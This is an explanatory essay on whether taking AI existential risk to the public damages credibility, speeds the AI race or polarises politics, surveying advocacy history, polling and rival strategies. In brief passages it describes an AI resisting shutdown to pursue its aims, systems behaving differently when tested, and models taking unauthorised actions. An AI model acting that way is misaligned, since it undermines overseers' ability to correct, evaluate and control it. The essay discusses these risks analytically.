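# Does bringing AI safety into the mainstream damage its credibility, speed up the AI race, or make it partisan?

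## What is the argument about, and how did AI risk become a public issue?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry arises because developers train these systems by rewarding them for results, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody yet has a dependable way to check what aims a system ends up with. While AI is weaker than the people who use it, a system with the wrong aims is a nuisance that someone can fix. An AI that could out-plan people, write its own software and copy itself to other computers might stop them from fixing it, because it could hardly achieve its aims if someone switched it off. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen.

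AI safety advocates, the people and groups who press for measures against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether to raise the issue with the general public. Some fear that publicity will damage their credibility, speed up the race to build the technology, or make the issue partisan.

Some fear that talk of extinction will damage AI safety's credibility because it sounds like a film plot. An official who would have listened to a careful researcher may stop listening after seeing the same claim on a placard. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that a popular campaign would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

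A less obvious fear is that publicizing AI risk could speed up the race. Warning that a technology might overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it might be, and a company or government could take that as a reason to build it first. Race dynamics are competition in which developers or states cut safety because they fear that a rival will get there first. That fear can also be used to argue against a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has resisted one, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

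Party division, or polarisation, is a widening gap between the positions of opposing parties' supporters or leaders. If one party takes up AI risk as its cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone, and any law then lasts only as long as the majority that supports it. People who want a mass movement worry about this too. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that his own cause must avoid this "at all costs".

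Advocates on the other side think that companies with this much money at stake will not slow down unless voters make them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on political science to argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions settle it. On AI, the paper argues, that means a strong technology lobby and an administration friendly to it. On this view, staying silent leaves the decision to them.

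### Four things that "the public cares" can mean

A good deal of the quarrel comes from running together awareness, concern, salience and organised pressure.

Awareness is having heard of something and knowing roughly what it is. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys by a research centre for AI governance, concludes that awareness of AI has risen steadily, though unevenly across the public. Concern is the worry people express when a pollster raises the subject. Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue, whatever their opinion of it; pollsters measure it by asking people to rank AI against other issues. Organised pressure is people acting together so that a politician or company that ignores them loses votes or money, or is embarrassed.

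Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Most of the 6% must therefore have had something else about AI in mind. The 2% is rough because the group is small and the figures are rounded, but only a large error would change these conclusions.

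Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

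The distinction matters because the feared harms don't all depend on the same thing. Polarisation probably needs salience, since parties have little reason to fight over issues voters ignore. A race needs only a few executives and officials to become aware of what the technology might do. So keeping the public uninformed could at best protect against some of the harms, and it would help least against a race that insiders had already begun.

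### From specialist forums to an election issue

In the 2000s, people discussed AI risk mostly on mailing lists and blogs and at a few small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument took place.

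AI risk got wider attention in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk also gave warnings that year, and Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research into how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, a mild request by later standards. OpenAI's founders announced the company that December.

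OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the spring of 2023 two public statements put existential risk from AI on the front pages. People often mention the statements together, but their signatories asked for very different things.

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked for a "public and verifiable" pause, which governments should impose if the labs would not agree to one. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Musk; the Apple co-founder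 Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Within days of the open letter, the Future of Life Institute was answering objections that correspond closely to the feared harms. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff responded to the charge that they were feeding hype. They said they assumed human-level AI was possible and perhaps close, but acknowledged that they might be wrong. They answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building something uncontrollable. They also described a race dynamic among the labs, which they suspected would privately like a pause but felt unable to stop alone.

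The letter also did slight damage to AI safety's credibility. It leaked before its planned release, pranksters added false names, and some genuine signatories qualified their support. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called it sensational and said it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. No lab carried out the pause that the letter proposed.

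The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its organisers had cut the message to one sentence, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no demand, deadline or named model, which made it easier to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, though none of them had backed the pause. So did Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and Bill Gates, who had declined to sign the earlier letter. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not sign.

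In the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the topic further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming eccentric. This publicity was meant to repair credibility, and it relied on the signatures. Readers did not have to follow the argument to notice that the heads of the leading labs had signed. But the statement was vague enough that a company leader could endorse it and then start a larger training run without contradicting it, which was not true of the pause letter.

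Some advocates had already begun protesting in public. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, but its early protests were small. By 2025 appeals to the public had become much blunter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that the way to pressure a company was to come every day and be "actually annoying".

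In 2026, AI risk reached a general audience. The most widely read piece of the year may have been a February essay, "Something Big Is Happening", with a reported 80 million views. Its author, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, advised workers to start using AI tools and was not campaigning for a pause. By September, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) was reporting for CNN on parents who wondered whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, was by then urging the Democrats to campaign on the issue in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (McKibben, 2026).

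In the same season, the group Guardrails Action threatened politicians in a letter with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to Gold (2026), *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Super PACs (committees that may spend without limit to influence a vote) focused mainly on AI spent $72.3 million in the November midterm elections, according to Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*. That total includes money from both supporters and opponents of regulation.

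### How worried people are

In the United States, at least, there is now enough good polling to show how far the issue has reached the public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

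A second poll makes it less likely that people with no real opinion just pick the cautious answer. In February 2026, Pew asked nearly the same question and recorded "not sure" as a separate answer. Sixteen percent were not sure, yet 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples to see how much the wording of the questions mattered. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. Many people choose a middle option when they are given one. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.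 When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Somebody who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could honestly answer "somewhat", so Jain's 27% is probably a better guide to how many people expect the worst. The 73% is also not clear evidence of a recent sharp rise in concern. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety was already citing a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and the two polls worded their questions differently.

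Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The jump came as ChatGPT was spreading and both public statements were in the news, so nobody can say how much of it the statements caused. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled again in 2026. Neither series seems to show public fear rising steadily as the warnings accumulated.

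The subject seems to have become more important in politics more recently, though again the size of the change depends on the measure. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more of them named other issues, such as the cost of living. Five months earlier, only 6% had put AI in their top two issues. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion over a busy summer. Much of it must come from the question, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor but can name only two top issues.

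Advocates in the United States argued for years over whether to make AI risk a public issue, and that choice has largely been made for them. Most people have heard of the danger and say it worries them, candidates talk about AI, and well-funded groups are spending money on both sides. An organisation can still work quietly with officials, but it will do so amid a public argument it doesn't control. Advocates still have to decide whether to talk about extinction or jobs, who should speak for them, and what to ask for. They disagree on the last of these. In the week after the midterms, Hiscott and Hendrycks described a dispute over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing the technology or to make sure the ones considered most responsible stay in the lead.

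## What are the rival strategies, and what does each have to assume?

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants governments to restrain AI developers, but they disagree about how to get governments to act. The expert strategy is to seek influence through researchers, officials and company leaders while keeping public attention low. The movement strategy is to organise the public to press governments and companies to act on AI risk. The coalition strategy is to combine concern about existential risk with more familiar worries about AI, such as jobs, children and data centres. Leicht, introduced in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* as a fellow at the American think tank Carnegie, rejects a popular movement and would prefer many small groups that each press a single issue.

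### Persuading officials and experts

The expert strategy is the oldest of the four. Researchers identify the dangers and convince a few officials and executives, who adopt testing rules or controls on computer chips. Few voters are watching, so the political parties have little reason to fight over these measures. The companies comply, and dangerous systems arrive later or with better safeguards.

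*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on LessWrong, gives reasons for addressing officials first. If voters split into camps for and against safety, the party opposed to it becomes hard to work with, and concerns that don't fit the other party's ideology start to be neglected. Most people care about what affects their daily lives, and AI may not hurt them visibly until it is too late. Lobbying is also quicker than changing millions of minds, which matters if dangerous AI is only a few years off. The post cites biological weapons and asteroids as risks that officials handled quietly, without popular demand. It adds that voters had little to do with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI or the export controls on chips.

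These precedents are weaker than they look. Nobody makes money from asteroids, so the astronomers who wanted to search for them faced no lobby. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, the year after a public scandal over a nerve-agent test that apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous germ-warfare programme, which makes it hard to call this one of the best-handled risks. Few voters had asked for the executive order, and few defended it when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

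The strategy fails if a convinced official is not free to act. An official can usually act quietly when the affected industry is small or doesn't mind, but AI companies are large and do mind.

### Asilomar, the favourite precedent

Supporters of the expert strategy often cite a meeting of biologists in 1975. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

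The following February, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they would postpone a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Congress considered several bills and passed none. No epidemic followed, and officials began relaxing the rules within a few years.

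The appeal for AI researchers is clear, because the people who understood the technology noticed the risk first, stopped voluntarily and wrote most of the rules themselves. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and named its AI principles after the place.

But the biologists had much less to lose. Most of them worked at universities on public grants, and they could continue their other research while a few experiments waited. A scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing that money. The leading AI developers are companies with private investors, and a pause would interrupt their main business. The 2023 pause letter made a request much like Berg's, and no lab carried it out. In a 2008 essay in Nature, Berg urged scientists at public institutions to act early on new risks, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

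The biologists could also test in stages whether their fear was justified. Researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus, which gave them good reason to worry less. Testing AI is harder, because a capable system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Asilomar wasn't very quiet either. Berg's letter was public, and reporters covered the meeting. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held packed hearings about a laboratory planned at Harvard, and the city halted the riskier work for several months. A panel of ordinary residents then studied the question and let the research go ahead with extra safeguards. In at least this case, a frightened public got involved and reached a moderate decision.

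### MIRI's turn to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent two decades on other plans before it tried persuading the public. Its original aim in 2000 was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want. By the end of 2020, Soares was writing that its latest research push had "largely failed".

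In a later strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably now take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope in research partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. The public's response had also surprised them. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for shutting down advanced AI development worldwide, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum that year by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI's leaders still thought their new policy work "very unlikely to save us", but they chose it because every other plan looked worse.

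In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems, and chose to be blunt. MIRI expected the usual legislative bargaining to weaken any safety law until it was useless. It thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, "including their children". It said many people at other organisations agreed in private but gave a watered-down version in public. MIRI accepted that its bluntness might get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term". It decided against organising protests, which it thought other groups would do better.

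Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's own staff, disagreed with its move away from the expert strategy. In a note to the strategy update, she argued that what was missing was stronger technical evidence for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the labs. She also expected more from influencing the labs and building a consensus among researchers than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

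Another objection is that when experts contradict each other in public, politicians have an excuse to ignore them all. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom above 90%, while other researchers who had studied the problem for years put it much lower. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless have to demand a shutdown, while those who think it is merely difficult will want to get on with solving it. The post suggests slowing down and working hard on alignment as a possible compromise, but doesn't argue for it.

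### What the book did

The largest test of MIRI's approach so far is the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Starting from the worry about unchecked aims, they argue that a system much more capable than people, made with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. They therefore want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book.

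MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Its endorsers included the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. This account comes from MIRI's own fundraising appeal, although MIRI also acknowledged there that it did not yet know whether any of this would lead to action.

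Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed sharply. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari of The Guardian thought that anyone who cared about the future had a responsibility to read it. In the wider dispute, moderates think a cautious message keeps doors open, and MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious messages. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that each side believes its sincere view is also the better public relations, which should make outsiders a little suspicious of both.

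### PauseAI and the politician who agrees but does nothing

MIRI supplies arguments, while PauseAI, the protest group founded in 2023, is trying to mobilise voters. Its organisers say that politicians who get a good briefing more or less believe it but then do nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a rich industry and none of their constituents have written to them about it. The organisers say they experienced this in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

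PauseAI's plan is for local groups to turn private worry into letters, meetings and votes, until a politician finds it safe to act. Enough governments would then sign a treaty pausing the most advanced AI development, probably after some shocking event had made it urgent. The organisers leave most of the policy detail to experts, while volunteers show that voters care. This version of the movement strategy therefore needs the expert strategy to work too.

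Its weak point is that the movement is small. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 in total, and its biggest demonstration had drawn about 300 people. Its organisers hope to reach critical mass in two or three years. The strategy fails if powerful AI arrives sooner, or if people who tell pollsters they are worried won't give their time to the movement.

### Joining other people's causes

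People who favour a coalition think that the risk of extinction alone will never draw large street protests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for starting from those concerns. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will inevitably deal with AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines recruiting a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy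 about AI at work and a teenager uses ChatGPT, while a data centre is being built behind the school.

Some advocates look for a shared complaint to hold a broad coalition together. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the concentration of power, which people can object to for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute has already put together a mixed alliance. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

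Transformer also blames the insiders for the present state of the debate, arguing that their work behind closed doors left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. The charge is unconvincing about the lobbyists, who follow money and would have come to Washington however many town halls the researchers had held. It is more convincing about the populists. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) observes that people who care a lot about AI no longer necessarily know a lot about it. Many seem to have formed their views during a fight over a local data centre, with nobody from AI safety present.

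A coalition can lower the risk of extinction only if the power it wins over AI companies covers the dangerous systems. An age limit on chatbots, for example, doesn't affect a model that a company is still training. The strategy therefore assumes that safety advocates will have enough influence in the coalition to get their own clauses into the law. That is doubtful at present. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" among AI's opponents.

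### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 3 September 2025, two weeks before the book came out. He argued that AI safety had two assets, genuine public support and high credibility with experts, and that a movement would endanger both. Some steps in his argument are stronger than others.

He argues first that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge the movement by whether it gets that demand, so changing the demand feels like betrayal. But useful demands in AI policy go out of date quickly, because they depend on things like how good Chinese models are and how much computing goes into training a model rather than running it. If campaigners had organised around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10^25 arithmetic operations, they would now be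 stuck with an unworkable demand. Modest measures such as whistleblower protection are more practical, but they don't bring people out to march.

Laws have this problem too. The European Union put the same 10^25 threshold into its AI Act in 2024, without a mass movement pushing for it. Campaigners can avoid the problem by naming an outcome instead of a number, as the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* does with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That demand doesn't go out of date as models improve, but whoever drafts the law still has the hard job of turning it into specific rules.

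Leicht's example is Brexit, where a movement united around one demand and then, he says, could not carry its supporters over to another. But Nigel Farage, the best-known leader of the UK Independence Party, later gathered many of the same voters behind Reform UK, largely over immigration, and the party won 14% of the vote in 2024. So a movement can change its demand, though Farage shifted to an issue his voters already cared about. His success is therefore weak evidence that a campaign could move its supporters from opposing data centres to caring about alignment.

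Leicht also argues that supporters cannot tell whether they are winning. A road-safety campaigner can move from seat belts to speed limits and count the deaths each time, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way. Some apparent victories, such as a company keeping a powerful model for internal use instead of releasing it, may make things worse. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. A campaigner could have called this a victory, but both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI told reporters it had begun training one on 28 August.

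This objection seems right about risk itself but too strong about everything else. A treaty with inspections would give people something to count, such as the number of large computing sites inspected. But a movement needs encouragement years before any such treaty exists.

Leicht then predicts that neighbouring causes will take over. A movement has to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and those issues are easier to campaign on than loss of control. PauseAI guards against this by making its national groups follow a common charter, and its central organisation can take away their right to use the name. These rules may keep PauseAI itself focused on its original cause, but they don't bind a larger anti-AI movement outside it.

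In 2026 the argument turned to that larger movement. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argued that even people who care only about catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the version most likely to pass would set safety back. He expected it to bind only the United States. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that this would happen only if safety advocates had just enough power to make a pause popular but not enough to shape it, and calls that a niche worry. It argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so advocates should join it and steer it.

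Leicht replied in the comments that he also expected the movement to come. He doubted that people worried about extinction could steer it precisely enough, and thought that joining it would mostly damage their own position. His argument is stronger, at least on the likely balance of power. Groups that bring most of the votes usually decide what goes into a bill, and a group that wants to stop data centres doesn't need to wait for a treaty with China. His alternative would begin with transparency rules and outside audits, but as his critic noticed, he doesn't explain what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build.

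The most original step in Leicht's argument is that donor funding can make real opposition look like astroturfing, a campaign organised or paid for by a few but presented as spontaneous public feeling. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip out a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was real. If wealthy safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed every phone call as the donors' work. He argues that politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a possible sign of the wider public mood, and that activists recruited with a donor's money are weak evidence of it.

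Good polls partly answer the accusation of astroturfing, since nobody can astroturf a random sample and several polls now find the same worry about AI. But polls measure concern better than salience, and a politician who wants to know whether voters will act on their concern looks at phone calls and crowds, which the accusation discredits. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". It is unclear whether such accusations work, since the industry's own super PACs are open to the same charge.

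Finally, Leicht expects moderates to take the blame for extremists. Most people know little about AI safety, so the most visible protester will define it for them, and shared donors make it hard for a research institute to deny any connection to the protest. He acknowledges research on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. He reads it as showing that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, and he doubts that the public could do so here.

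### Many small groups instead

Leicht would focus on organisations that each speak for a particular group of people on a particular issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Others might represent artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. Each group could win specific laws without pretending to be an AI safety movement, and their pressure would give the experts political cover to negotiate over catastrophic risks.

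Under this strategy, a group for illustrators can't easily drift into other causes, and nobody will blame a research institute for what that group does. But the astroturfing objection still applies. If the same few donors funded the illustrators, the students and the union members, a hostile journalist would have a better story than a single, openly named movement could provide. The strategy works only if the groups would more or less exist without those donors. It also assumes that passing laws on copyright and child protection makes it easier to pass one on extinction risk, but a legislature might just as easily decide that it has now dealt with AI.

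Events in the autumn of 2026 didn't settle which strategy works. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to AI risk in mid-September, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by the end of the month, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October. Officials and executives did the negotiating, as the expert strategy recommends, but the public was watching. The sequence alone can't show whether public attention made a difference.

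The strategies also depend on different assumptions about how much time is available. Persuading an official can take a month, while a movement takes years to build and is of little use if a crisis comes when it is only half built. The table lists what each strategy needs.

| Strategy | Who holds it | What must be true about the public | What must be true about politicians | What must be true about time |
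|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*; Thiergart, in her dissent at MIRI | It pays little attention, or at least doesn't split by party | Once convinced, they will act against a rich industry without pressure from voters | Officials can act before AI becomes a party fight; dangerous AI may be close |
| Movement | PauseAI; MIRI, which makes the public case but does not organise protests | Worried people will organise around extinction itself | They agree in private and need voters behind them, in several countries at once | There are at least two or three years to build before the decisive moment |
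| Coalition | McCoy; Sherman; in part the Future of Life Institute | People who join over jobs, children or data centres will accept extinction as part of the cause | They will write laws that reach the most advanced systems as well as everyday products | Familiar harms win power over companies before extreme ones arrive |
| Narrow groups | Leicht, with Encode as his model | Real constituencies exist for each issue without donors inventing them | Small laws make them readier to pass larger ones | There is time to go step by step |

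## Do early or repeated warnings use up credibility?

PauseAI's organisers are afraid of running out of time, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has worried that AI safety advocates might have won attention too early. When he wrote about this in June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years off, and perhaps twenty or thirty. The public was hearing a more urgent message, partly because news coverage usually leaves out caveats and partly because some experts had given short estimates, such as Hinton's range of five to twenty years.

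Ó hÉigeartaigh described how 2028 might look if his guess was right. AI would have brought many of the promised benefits and some everyday harms, but nothing close to extinction. The alarm of 2023 would seem silly, like *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about economic collapse that many people now remember as a failed prophecy. Politicians who had risked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed. Advocates would then struggle most to win support as the real danger got closer, when they most needed it.

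He wanted advocates to admit that nobody knew the date and to explain why it made sense to act anyway. He did not conclude that the warnings had been a mistake.

One commenter replied that AI would keep improving visibly even if dangerous AI was decades away, so people looking back from 2033 on ten years of impressive progress would hardly think that those who worried in 2023 had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter was less sure, because millions of people who had used impressive products without harm might decide that the worriers had nearly delayed something wonderful.

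Something like the second commenter's prediction came true first. In August 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the "doomer" story had been wrong because no company had pulled far ahead of the others with a self-improving AI. An official was treating the lack of a catastrophe as evidence against the warnings after only two years.

Attitudes in Washington then changed again, and any credibility that earlier warnings had used up in Congress came back quickly. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican known for wanting to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

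Polls don't show the public tiring of warnings either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people were tiring of the warnings, three years of them should have lowered both figures. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity and only 22% thought the risk was very small or absent. Politico published that poll about a week after Coxon resigned, so it may have measured alarm near its peak.

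So far, the first commenter has been closer to the truth than Ó hÉigeartaigh, though perhaps not for the reason given. Axios notes that most people still find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. Progress in everyday products therefore can't be the whole explanation. An insider's resignation seems to have shifted opinion more that month.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also hasn't been properly tested yet. It concerned the case where the danger is more than ten years away, and nobody knows yet whether it is. If progress stalled in 2027, the embarrassment could be worse than he imagined, because the warnings of 2026 are louder than those of 2023 and some name much closer dates.

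### What weather warnings show about false alarms

Psychologists have studied the crying-wolf effect most carefully with weather forecasts, where false alarms are common and easy to count. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving them unsalted on a night when it froze cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

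Most of the students got advice from a computer, which the researchers set to recommend salt at different levels of risk. A cautious setting caught every freeze but raised many false alarms. A stricter one raised fewer but missed some freezes. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing each night. The dissertation behind the paper, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), gives the results for the 354 students in the analysis. Trust scores run from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference compared with getting none, and a higher score means that students followed it more.

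| Computer advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust: advice only / with probability | Compliance: advice only / with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

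The students trusted the advice less when it raised more false alarms, but the effect was modest. There was no statistically significant difference in trust, compliance or decision quality between the 20% and 30% settings. At the strictest setting, students largely stopped following the advice, possibly because it had missed so many freezes. Showing the probability of a freeze helped more than cutting false alarms. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

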